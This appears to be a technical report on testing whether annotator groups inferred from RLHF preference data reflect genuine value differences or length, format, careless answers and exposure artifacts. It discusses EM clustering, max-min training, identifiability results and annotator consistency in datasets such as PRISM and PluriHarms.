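# Testing whether inferred preference groups reflect spurious features or genuine value differences

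## What an inferred preference group is and what could have produced it

Developers train AI chatbots partly on human judgments. An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the choice make up a preference pair. The developers use many thousands of these pairs to fit a reward model, a program that scores any response. They then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

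An inferred preference group is a set of annotators whom an algorithm has grouped together because they made similar choices. The algorithm uses only those choices, with no information about anyone's age, country or politics. Annotators often disagree, and the usual procedure averages out their disagreement. In recent years, some researchers have tried to use it instead by sorting annotators into these groups.

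People in an inferred preference group may share values, or they may make similar choices because they all like bullet points. Careless annotators can also end up in the same group simply because no reward model fits them. Telling these cases apart first requires knowing how the groups form.

### From choices to scores

Most of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every response has a score r, and the gap between two scores determines a probability:

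P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 3 has a 95% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice, a neural network computes the score r from the text, using whatever in the text helps predict choices. A sound argument and a bulleted list can both raise the score, and the formula has no term that distinguishes them.

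A single reward model assumes that everybody shares one set of scores. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) showed in *MaxMin-RLHF* that when this is false, the best-fitting single model reproduces the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) proved in *MiCRo* that some error then remains however flexible the reward function is, and that the lower bound on this error rises as the groups' average choice probabilities spread apart.

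*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats. If both groups choose consistently, averaging their choices gives the direct answer a 60% probability of being preferred, which corresponds to a score lead of only about 0.4. Training still pushes the chatbot toward the higher-scoring answer, so the 40% get direct answers too.

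Chakraborty and colleagues measured the effect with two groups of simulated annotators. One group preferred answers that an elementary school pupil could follow, and the other preferred answers that only a doctoral student could. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, the reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

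### How an algorithm finds groups

The standard tool is expectation-maximization (EM), a general method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Here the hidden part is which group each annotator belongs to. The version in *MaxMin-RLHF* runs as follows, for a number of groups K that the researcher picks beforehand:

1. Start with K different reward models.
2. For each annotator, multiply together the Bradley-Terry probabilities of all the choices that person made, once under each reward model. Assign the annotator to the model with the largest product.
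3. Refit each reward model on the choices of the annotators now assigned to it.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the assignments settle.

Because step 2 multiplies probabilities across choices, small differences compound quickly. If an annotator made 60 choices, and one reward model gives each a probability of 60% while the other gives it 55%, the full record is about 185 times as probable under the first model. An assignment can therefore look very firm even when the two models barely differ on any single comparison.

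*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses essentially the same objective. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to people who label a robot's movements good or bad, but with a different step 3. In this "leaky" version, every user keeps a small weight in the fits of the other groups, so that the fit for a small group does not simply overfit to its members' quirks. Kim, Lee and colleagues proved that the fit never gets worse from one round to the next and that it converges. This guarantee is only about fit, and it would hold just as well for a population with no groups.

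The number of groups is also chosen rather than discovered. Park and colleagues describe a trade-off in which having more groups lets each reward model match its members more closely but leaves it less data to learn from. Kim and colleagues let whoever deploys the robots set the number of groups, K, based on factors such as regulatory burden, and they split the same 30 users into two, three and five groups.

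As an invented example, suppose 400 annotators each judge 60 preference pairs, and an EM algorithm with K = 2 returns group A with 260 members and group B with 140. Members of B pick long answers laid out as lists more often than members of A do. They also more often pick cautious answers, such as ones that add warnings or recommend seeing a doctor. This pattern is plausible because warnings add length and tend to come in lists.

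Sorting annotators by their choices guarantees some difference between A and B, even if the annotators all have the same preferences. If all 400 annotators were identical and picked the longer answer with probability one half, some would by chance pick it 36 times out of 60 and others 24 times. If we ranked them by that count and split the list in the middle, the upper half would have picked the longer answer about 55% of the time and the lower half about 45%. This gap would disappear on new comparisons. An algorithm that fits a neural network can split annotators on many features besides length, so it can find larger chance gaps.

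### What the groups are for

After inferring the groups, a developer can train a separate chatbot for each, as Park and colleagues propose, or train a single chatbot to try to serve them all. Chakraborty and colleagues take the second approach with max-min training, which is based on the egalitarian rule in social choice theory of judging an outcome by how the worst-off fare. In each round, the procedure scores the chatbot's current answers with every group's reward model and finds the group with the lowest average score. It then updates the chatbot toward that group's reward model, with a penalty that limits how far the chatbot drifts from its starting point.

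The max-min method worked in simulation. One simulated group wanted schoolchild-level answers and the other wanted doctoral-level answers. GPT-4, used as the judge, preferred the max-min chatbot to the starting model 57.5% of the time by one group's standard and 60% by the other's. A chatbot trained with a single reward model, built from data split ten to one between the groups, was preferred 55% and 45% of the time.

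The same mechanism makes a false group harmful. In the invented example, B contains 35% of the annotators, but in any round where B comes last, its reward model alone determines the direction of the update. The method is meant to do this when B is a minority with a different view of how careful a chatbot should be, but if B is 140 people who like lists, it trains the chatbot to give everyone lists.

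The result would be odder still if B's members were careless and clicked at random. Their reward model would give nearly every response the same score, because no scores predict random clicks. Hardly any change to the chatbot would then raise B's average, so B could stay in last place while the updates kept training the chatbot toward a preference that nobody has. Whether this happens depends partly on accident, because comparing the groups' averages requires a common zero, and the Bradley-Terry formula fixes only the gaps between scores within each group.

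A worked example by Park and colleagues shows how much influence taking a minimum can give a few people. It uses a related rule that pools annotators' stated probabilities by taking the lowest one for each answer and rescaling. All annotators but one give the second of two answers a probability of 80%, and the remaining annotator gives it 40%. With honest reports, the pooled figure is 67%. If the dissenter exaggerates and reports 13%, the pooled figure falls to 40%, which is the dissenter's true view, no matter how many other annotators there are. Park and colleagues are worried about strategic lying, but a group that exists only through a quirk of the data would affect the result in much the same way without anyone lying.

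### Four explanations for one split

What could have produced group B? There are four main candidates.

**A value difference.** B's members consider different things important or right, and this difference persists over time and across topics and wordings. For example, they might believe that it is better for a chatbot to warn too often than too rarely.

A **surface feature** is a property of a response's form or type that one can measure without judging its merit, such as length, list formatting or refusal. If a surface feature produced group B, its members like long lists, and they appear to prefer caution only because cautious answers tend to be long.

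**Unstable or careless answers.** B's members were tired, guessed, or read the instructions differently from one day to the next.

An inferred group is an **artifact** if something other than the annotators' preferences produced it. The cause may be differences in which prompts, responses and source models each annotator saw, or it may be the algorithm's chosen K and random starting point.

Researchers who infer groups already know this. In an appendix, Chakraborty and colleagues list social background and personal bias as reasons why annotators disagree, but also differences in training and quality control, and ambiguous wording.

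A feature is spurious when it predicts choices but is not what the reward model is meant to learn, so a surface feature can be spurious for one purpose and not for another. Gârbacea counts preferring a concise definition to a detailed explanation as a legitimate difference between users. That seems right for a chatbot that adapts to each user, but the same preference would be a poor basis for deciding how cautious a medical answer should be. Gârbacea also notes that a preference for answers that admit uncertainty may express epistemic humility, which is a value. It may equally be a taste for a certain tone, and either could produce the same recorded choices.

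The explanations do lead to different expectations once one collects more evidence:

| If B comes from... | On a new round of comparisons | When length and format are equal within a pair | In evidence from outside the choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| a value difference | mostly the same people land in B, on new topics too | B still picks the cautious answer more often | B's answers to separate questions about values differ in a matching direction |
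| a surface feature | mostly the same people land in B | B's extra caution shrinks or disappears | little connection with values |
| unstable or careless answers | membership reshuffles, and people contradict their own earlier choices | no steady pattern in either direction | signs of low effort, perhaps, such as very fast answers |
| an artifact | B dissolves when everyone judges the same pairs, or when the algorithm restarts | no steady pattern once everyone sees comparable pairs | membership follows the batch of pairs or the settings of the algorithm |

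Repeating the comparisons can't separate values from a taste for lists, because both persist. Separating them requires pairs in which caution and format vary independently. Repetition also misses some of the carelessness described in the table, because someone who always clicks the longer answer without reading is consistent and will pass any test of stability. More than one row can be true of B at once, since people who want more warnings may also like lists.

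### How researchers have checked their own groups

The most common check uses planted groups, which researchers build into the data themselves. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play the annotators and gave each one an instruction that fixed its preferences. They used three pairs of groups. The first was the schoolchild and doctoral pair, the second contrasted a preference for concise answers with one for very informative answers, and the third contrasted a preference for friendly and funny answers with one for unfriendly answers. Each run had 60 simulated users, split evenly between two groups. In the results they report, EM had put every user in the right group after the fourth round.

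Kim and colleagues used scripts to simulate 30 robot users, assigning each user weights on three qualities of movement, such as stability and energy efficiency. With 50 labels per user, their method grouped users with similar weights better than the alternatives did. With two groups the advantage was slight, but with five the method scored 0.54 on a common index of cluster separation (maximum 1), against 0.27 for the best alternative. In separate tests of the resulting robot policies, the method kept most of its advantage when they corrupted 16% and then 28% of the labels. They leave real human preferences to future work.

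These tests on planted groups are useful for checking whether the algorithm finds such groups when they exist. They cannot show what a returned group such as B represents, because the researcher decided in advance what the planted groups would be. Planted groups are also probably easier to find than real ones. Chakraborty and colleagues, for example, gave their two groups opposite instructions, made them equal in size, and told the algorithm the correct K.

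EM recovered all the planted tastes, but concise versus informative is very nearly a difference in length, and reading level and tone are also close to matters of style. If EM also recovered the groups among 400 simulated annotators who differed only in how much caution they thought right, the method would find both value groups and length groups, and finding B would favor neither explanation.

Two of the studies use real annotators, and both test prediction. Park and colleagues took the five most active workers from a public dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, with 5,373 training comparisons each, and sorted them into two clusters. With the larger of two language models, training a separate reward model for each cluster predicted held-out choices significantly better than training a single one. The workers therefore probably differed in some lasting way. Nobody examined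 what the difference was, and with five workers in two clusters, one cluster has at most two members.

The gain was far smaller in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026), which split 21 workers from the same dataset into two groups. The group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, against 52.1% for a single model and 50% for guessing. The paper also cites pairs of workers with very similar learned profiles, each a list of eight numbers, as evidence that the workers fall into groups. The highest similarity it lists is 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1. But 21 workers make 210 pairs, and if their profiles were random lists of eight numbers, one would expect about one pair to reach 0.8 by chance. When the profiles were made twice as long, the paper listed different pairs as similar, as one would expect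 if the similarities were an artifact.

*MiCRo* uses "subpopulation" to mean a hidden component of the comparisons, not a set of people. Each comparison belongs to one of K components with a probability that depends on the prompt, so the same annotator can fall under one component for a recipe and another for a proof. Shen and colleagues tested the components on two datasets that rate responses separately for qualities such as correctness, humor and verbosity. They turned each quality into choices by letting the higher-rated response win, mixed the choices together, and measured how well the best component predicted the choices for each quality. Average accuracy was 92% on one dataset, well above a single reward model, and 81% on the other, modestly above it.

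The structure is again planted, although the texts are more realistic. Verbosity is one of the qualities, so a component that tracks length counts as a success. Length is also easy to learn. On one dataset, a plain reward model with no components predicted 88% of the verbosity choices but only 67% of the correctness choices.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) remark in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* that researchers rarely examine what such components contain. Their paper does so most directly. They kept the data and architecture of *MiCRo* and changed only the training objective, adding penalties that push each prompt toward few components and make the components more distinct. On a dataset with known topics, they checked whether the prompts that most strongly activated a component shared a topic. With the new penalties 85% did, compared with 61% with a conventional objective and 50%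 with the *MiCRo* objective. On a large collection of real preference data, the new model's components corresponded to kinds of task, such as competition mathematics, multiple-choice questions and summaries.

Overall accuracy barely changed. On the large collection, the new model predicted 83.8% of choices, the conventional one 84.8%, the *MiCRo* version 84.7%, and a reward model with no components 83.5%. The same data therefore produced quite different components depending on a penalty the researchers chose, while all the versions predicted choices about equally well. We can't tell from accuracy which set of components is real, or whether any of them is. Similarly, we would expect a reward model to predict the choices of B's members well whether they cared about caution or about lists.

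## Collecting data that can tell the explanations apart

Nobody can work out where group B came from if the people who collected the choices kept too few records. HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset, holds 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators. But as Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) note in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, it does not show which annotator made which choice, so nobody can sort the annotators into groups.

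To run the tests in the rest of this report, a developer needs:

- an identifier for each annotator (a random number will do)
- many choices per annotator, preferably dozens
- some preference pairs that every annotator judges
- a few pairs that the same annotator judges twice, some time apart
- the order in which the responses appeared on the screen
- the model that wrote each response
- the date, batch and recruitment wave of each annotator

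Response order is easy to overlook. Some people favor whichever response comes first, and if the software usually put the longer one first, this habit would look like a preference for longer responses.

### Why one choice per annotator is not enough

Suppose each annotator chooses once between a cautious answer, A, and a direct one. Half of the annotators pick A with 90% probability, and the other half pick it with 10% probability. Overall, A wins 50% of the comparisons, as it would if every annotator were indifferent and picked at random. Collecting one choice from each of a million more annotators would not distinguish the two populations, because A would still win 50% of the comparisons in both.

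A second, comparable choice from each annotator distinguishes these explanations. Someone in the first group picks the cautious answer twice with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the direct answer twice with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so their two choices match 82% of the time. The match rate is the same in the second group, but only 50% for indifferent annotators.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of the other answer as −1, and let m be one annotator's average over many repetitions. In the example, m is +0.8 for one half of the annotators and −0.8 for the other. The variance of m across annotators, which they write as τ, measures lasting disagreement, and here it equals 0.64. They show that

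P(two different annotators disagree) − P(one annotator gives two different answers) = τ / 2

In the example, this is 50% − 18% = 32%. If everyone is indifferent, both probabilities are 50% and the difference is zero.

There is also a third way to get an even split. Annotators may think that the two answers are equally good, but the form makes them pick one. The extreme cases look like this:

| Population | Share choosing A | One annotator's two choices match | Share who would press "no preference" |
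|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between the two | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal groups with fixed, opposite preferences | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Everyone sees a tie | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If each person makes only one anonymous choice, any test for distinguishing two of these populations will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Repeating questions identifies the population in the second row, and adding a "no preference" button identifies the one in the third.

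The proof assumes that an annotator's two choices are independent given that person's preferences. People who remember their first answer and repeat it violate this assumption, which makes their preferences look more lasting than they are. Leaving time between repeats, or using a different pair that poses the same contrast, helps avoid this. Saravanan and colleagues also point out that τ includes every lasting difference between annotators, whether it comes from their values or from a stable misreading of the instructions.

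Two choices per annotator are enough only when the two groups differ sharply. If the groups picked A 60% and 40% of the time, an annotator's two choices would match 52% of the time, compared with 50% if all annotators were indifferent. It would take about 2,500 annotators for that gap to reach two standard errors. Asking each person more questions requires far fewer annotators. With 60 comparable choices each, indifferent annotators would pick A about 30 times, with a standard deviation of about 4. In the split population, the standard deviation would be about 7, and 400 annotators would be enough to show the difference clearly.

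### What choices between two responses can identify

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, ask whether single choices could reveal groups if annotators compared many different pairs. They assume that an annotator's score for a response is a weighted sum of its features, such as length and caution, with weights that differ between people. Suppose half of the population has some set of weights and the other half has the exact opposite. If the first half scores A higher than B by d, then

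P(A chosen over B) = ½ sigmoid(d) + ½ sigmoid(−d) = ½

This holds for every pair and any weights. A population that splits evenly over length therefore produces the same single choices as one that splits evenly over caution. If each annotator makes only one choice, even an unlimited number of annotators would not be enough to tell whether group B's preferences concern lists or warnings.

Chidambaram and colleagues show that asking annotators for the best of three responses can solve the problem. Suppose annotators see a short, a medium and a long answer, and each step in length adds two points to an answer's value for half of the population and subtracts two for the other half. Each half mostly picks its own extreme, so the medium answer wins only 12% of the time, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent. The theorem behind this comes from econometrics and requires that the responses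 vary enough on every feature and that what annotators see is unrelated to their preferences.

In a simulation by Chidambaram and colleagues, offering three options per question instead of two improved predictions modestly. Each simulated user had one of three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and made one choice. With two options, the best of the models fitted to the inferred groups predicted 52% and 55% of the choices of the two opposed types. With three options, the figure was 58% for both. Models trained with the true types, on more data, reached 76% and 77%.

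Many two-way choices from the same person also work. If an annotator judges enough pairs that differ in enough ways, only one set of weights fits that person's choice probabilities. The number of pairs needed grows with the number of features, so the method is infeasible for the thousands of features inside a neural network. But for a regression on five named features, 60 choices can give a usable but noisy estimate.

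The negative result has one important exception. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that single two-way choices almost always determine the scores of two Bradley-Terry groups if everyone compares items from one shared set of at least five. Counting the unknowns suggests why five is the threshold. Five items form ten pairs, which give ten observable percentages for nine unknowns (four score gaps for each group, plus the groups' relative size). Four items would give only six percentages for seven unknowns. Two equally large groups with exactly opposite preferences are among the rare exceptions to the theorem. The theorem also assumes that the percentages are known perfectly. Chatbot data seldom comes close to this, because most datasets have a different pair of responses for nearly every comparison.

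Annotator identifiers are useful even to a developer who isn't interested in groups. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous choices are not enough to determine even the average of the annotators' scores.

### How exposure creates false groups

Annotators who all have the same preferences can still end up in different inferred groups if they saw different prompts, responses or source models.

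Suppose every annotator picks the cautious response 80% of the time for health questions and 30% of the time for recipes. One annotator gets 45 health questions and 15 recipes, and picks the cautious response about 40 times out of 60. Another gets 15 health questions and 45 recipes, and picks it about 25 times. An algorithm that groups annotators by overall caution would put the first in group B and the second in group A, even though their preferences are the same for both kinds of question.

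A reward model that takes the prompt as input could learn that caution suits health questions but not recipes. But if one group's reward model starts by chance with more health questions, it gets better at predicting choices about health, and EM then assigns it more of the annotators who saw health questions. The groups can end up matching topics, much as Wang and colleagues' components matched kinds of task.

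Source models can have the same effect. If the longer answers come from a strong model in one batch and from a weak model that pads its text in another, annotators who simply want correct answers will appear to like length in the first batch and dislike it in the second.

The identification theorem for three options rules all of this out by assumption. Chidambaram and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that annotators receive prompts at random, but in many datasets annotators write their own. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) explains that a user's objective then shapes both what the user asks and which answer the user prefers. Its experiment uses the two parts of HH-RLHF, in which the type of prompt and the annotator's objective match completely, and varies how closely they match. When the match is complete, no annotator with one objective judges the other type of prompt,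 so a reward model must extrapolate to those cases.

The answers a person sees early in a conversation can also affect which ones they see later. In PRISM, a public dataset, about 1,500 people from many countries talked with chatbots and rated the answers. The candidate answers in the first turn of a conversation came from a pool of 21 models, and the model with the highest-rated answer supplied all the candidates for the later turns. Two people with identical tastes could be shown different models in the first turn and then judge quite different answers for the rest of the conversation.

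### Source models and recruitment waves

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured whether reward models pick up traces of how a dataset was created. They trained 25 small reward models, each on the choices of a different subset of annotators, so that 20 models trained on each preference pair and five did not. For each pair, they compared the average probabilities the two groups gave to the recorded choice. A large gap means that models get the choice right mainly when they have trained on it, which they count as memorization. They then trained another small network to predict the gap from features of the responses and annotators, and calculated how much each kind of feature contributed.

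In PRISM, the identity of the source model contributed most, with an average contribution of 0.45, compared with 0.25 for how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response, 0.20 for length and complexity, and 0.06 for the annotator's characteristics. The reward models had learned which chatbots people usually prefer, and they memorized many of the cases in which the annotator chose a response from a usually less preferred chatbot.

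Verhoeven and colleagues also studied the English part of Community Alignment, a public dataset from Meta in which a single model wrote all the responses. Strength of preference had the largest effect (0.47), followed by the annotator's characteristics (0.19). Much of the effect of annotator characteristics came from annotators with at most a secondary education. These annotators did not differ from the others in their English or in the topics they discussed, but nearly all had joined in a second recruitment wave aimed at less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorized an artifact of the sampling strategy.

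That may be right, but the data can't establish it because the second wave contained almost nobody with more education. Wave and education therefore nearly coincide, and a real difference in what less educated annotators prefer could produce the same result. Recruiting people of every education level in both waves would have made it possible to separate the effect of wave from the effect of education.

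Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's other limits. The memorization scores are noisy because the study used only five models to estimate performance on each unseen pair. It also held out whole annotators at a time, so differences between pairs may be mixed up with differences between people, though scores varied more within annotators than between them. The features explained 39% of the variation in memorization in PRISM and about a third in Community Alignment, but these associations don't show that the features cause memorization. The main models had one billion parameters, and a three-billion-parameter version gave very similar results, but neither is evidence about much larger models.

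They also fitted each reward model to all annotators at once and never inferred groups. The result still matters for anyone who does infer groups, because a reward model that responds to the style of particular chatbots could sort annotators by which chatbots they happened to see.

### Separating exposure from preference

The most direct remedy is to have every annotator judge the same block of pairs. If two people disagree on one of these pairs, the reason can't be that they saw different responses. Shared responses also help put scores on a common scale. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) explains that comparisons determine a set of Bradley-Terry scores only if they link all the items, directly or through other items. When two batches have no response in common, any comparison of scores between them depends on how the neural network generalizes from one text to another.

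No annotator can judge every item, so a developer should randomly assign the remaining prompts, responses and source models, along with the response order. Random assignment balances exposure only on average. If two topics are equally common and each annotator gets 60 prompts, about one annotator in four will still get a split at least as uneven as 35 to 25.

Comparing annotators within each type of prompt removes most of the remaining confounding. In the health and recipe example, both annotators pick the cautious response about 80% of the time on health questions, so the apparent difference disappears. But the estimates are less precise because each one uses fewer prompts. With only 15 health questions, an annotator's rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

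In the example of 400 annotators with 60 judgments each, a developer might use 25 judgments for shared pairs, 25 for randomly assigned pairs and 10 for repeats. Dropping prompts that annotators write themselves would also have a drawback, because people ask about what matters to them. A religious annotator's questions about prayer, for example, may bring out values that a fixed list of prompts would miss. The developer can collect both kinds of prompts, provided they check that groups found with the annotators' own prompts also appear on the shared ones.

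When existing data have uneven coverage, a few well-chosen additions can help. If an annotator never saw two responses that differed in caution, we can't use caution to tell which group they belong to. The algorithm in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2025) bases its uncertainty about each user on the features that the user's comparisons cover least, and an extension selects new comparisons to fill those gaps. In their experiments, 500 rounds of selected comparisons beat randomly chosen ones by 58%, measured by how far the resulting recommendations fell short of the best ones. They were trying to serve users better and did not examine what the groups meant, but the same selection would also help tell spurious features from value differences.

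### The responses have to differ on the value

Even perfect records can't reveal a value difference between annotators if the responses they compare never differ on that value. For example, annotators who disagree about religion may make the same choices if every answer they see is secular.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested how often this happens. They surveyed 15,000 people, using representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel or writing advice, and picked the best of four responses. Two of the responses expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's default answer. The researchers focused on two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic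 and physical security, to self-expression values.

People in all five countries differed widely on both dimensions, but the 21 language models that answered the same prompts did not. Their English answers were almost all secular-rational and favored self-expression, which matched the preferences of only 41% of the people surveyed. When a model produced four answers independently, as developers usually have it do, at least one was traditional in 15% of cases and at least one expressed survival values in 30%. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead asked a single model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

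They also tested how this affects learning. Using prompts and responses from PRISM, they had GPT-4o choose the response in each pair that was closer to a given value, such as traditional values. Chatbots trained on these choices hardly moved toward the value, even though GPT-4o had applied it throughout. When they replaced the responses with deliberately diverse ones, the fine-tuned chatbots beat their starting versions about 70–90% of the time. The experiment shows that a group of annotators with a strong and consistent value could leave little trace of it in PRISM. It does not show that people with those values would like the trained chatbots, because GPT-4o both made the choices and scored the results.

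Meta built Community Alignment on this finding. The two datasets compare as follows:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts with at least 10 annotators | none | 2,582 |
| Source of the first responses | a pool of 21 models | one model: three answers written to be diverse and one default answer |
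| What annotators recorded | a score from 1 to 100 for each response | the best of four responses |

PRISM and Community Alignment both asked annotators to start conversations about values, but the responses the annotators compared varied in different ways. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that picks out recurring features, to list how the responses within each pair differed. In PRISM, they differed mostly in style, tone and refusal. On a topic such as abortion, one response would give substantive information and the other would decline to answer. Community Alignment's responses were fairly constant in style but varied in content, so one might stress sustainability or suggest a cheaper option. Movva and colleagues think this is likely due to how each project generated its responses.

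If group B appeared in PRISM, the evidence that it prefers caution would therefore come largely from pairs in which one response refused or hedged and the other answered. Such responses also tend to differ in length and tone, which is what makes B hard to interpret. Community Alignment is better suited to finding a value difference, and its use of a single source model removes one kind of uneven exposure. But a model asked to write a "traditional" answer might also make it warmer or shorter than the others, and the effects of value and style would again be hard to separate. A developer can check for this before annotation starts by measuring the length, format and tone of the candidate responses.

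## Checking that the answers and the groups are stable

With the right records, a developer can check whether group B's members would make the same choices again, and whether the algorithm would put the same people together again. If either check fails, there is little point in asking what B's members value.

### Answers with no preference behind them

People often answer questions they have no opinion about. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many survey respondents gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this and later research to the people who annotate AI responses, and sorts their answers into four types.

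A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference and responds only because the task requires it. A constructed preference is a judgment formed on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, people choose differently when they read about a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate". A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the procedure, such as an annotator misunderstanding the task. A genuine preference tends to persist over time and across wordings, although it may be weak.

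Ghafouri and colleagues would discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, and fix the task where it produces artifacts. They would use methods that represent several groups only for genuine preferences. On this view, B should have its own reward model only if its members' choices mostly reflect genuine preferences.

### How often annotators contradict themselves

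Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. They counted the two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 similar pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. They also used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which had 100 people rate how harmful 150 prompts were. There, 240 of 673 similar pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

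Neither figure is a simple retest rate. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical responses. In the others, the annotator may have reacted to a difference between the responses. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. An appendix gives 54.9% for a pool of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, probably because that pool contains many different responses to the same prompt.

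In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the consistency check used seven pairs of similar prompts. In four of these pairs, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the annotator correctly rated the more harmful prompt at least 15 points higher.

The three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent are a fairer test, although only one researcher made that judgment. For these pairs, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to another wording of the same request. The average ratings of those two wordings were 80 and 65. Many annotators may therefore have seen a difference that the researcher did not.

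The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person gave different scores to an identical prompt and response from the same model. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. Ghafouri and colleagues read each case and classified it:

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | a polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
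| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | a reply that merely repeated the user's question scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | an answer agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because the scores differed, so we can't use the table to estimate how common non-attitudes are among annotators in general. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were non-attitudes, while none of the four involving contested values were. They take this as evidence that the types are meaningful. But they used the kind of content to help decide the type, so some of the association follows from the method.

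Some contradictions may also have arisen because an annotator saw several greetings together and scored each one relative to the others. Contradictions about greetings matter little to a developer studying group B. Each repeated pair should contain a cautious and a direct response to a question where people could plausibly care about the difference.

### Dropping inconsistent annotators can drop a viewpoint

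Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency changes the overall judgment of harm. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator, they calculated how much the person's ratings varied within each theme and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means knowing the theme does not help predict the rating.

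The half of the annotators with lower ratios rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased toward permissive judgments. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, although the abstract describes them as the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators. Dropping the half with higher ratios would raise the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points.

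The ratio also may not measure inconsistency, because it never compares two answers to the same question. PluriHarms deliberately contains both mild and severe prompts. Someone who rates everything about self-harm near 90 gets a low ratio, while someone who distinguishes prevention advice from a request for methods gets a higher one. The 13-point gap could therefore partly reflect a real disagreement about whether the topic or the details make a prompt harmful. A developer who removed everyone with a high ratio might remove one side of a value difference and believe they had removed noise.

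The second headline result is that filtering flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and checked whether most of them rated a prompt above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The 18.6% apparently comes from adding these together, which gives 28 of 150 prompts. Dropping the less consistent half accounts for 17 of them, or 11% of all prompts. Li and colleagues chose 64% of their prompts from the three middle levels of harm, where a small shift can easily change a majority. Ordinary prompts would probably flip less often.

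Ghafouri and colleagues answer several objections to their argument:

- A better noise model could absorb the inconsistencies, for example by estimating a separate error rate for each annotator. They reply that a single noise term would treat an answer with no information about values the same as one that depends on the wording.
- Errors might average out across many annotators. They reply that this fails if the errors lean in one direction, for which their main evidence is the 13-point gap.
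- Perhaps annotators were just inattentive. They reply that the contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with content and wording.
- Repeating questions costs money. They estimate that a light version would add 5–10% to the cost of annotation.

They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in other datasets, or whether filtering improves the resulting reward models. They found that age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted an annotator's ratio. The ratio varied more between themes than between people, so a developer should examine repeated answers theme by theme before blaming particular annotators.

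### Using repeated pairs

In the running example, each of the 400 annotators judges 10 pairs twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and showing the two in separate sessions where possible. Separate sessions help because someone who is tired or upset throughout one session may answer a pair the same way both times but differently a week later.

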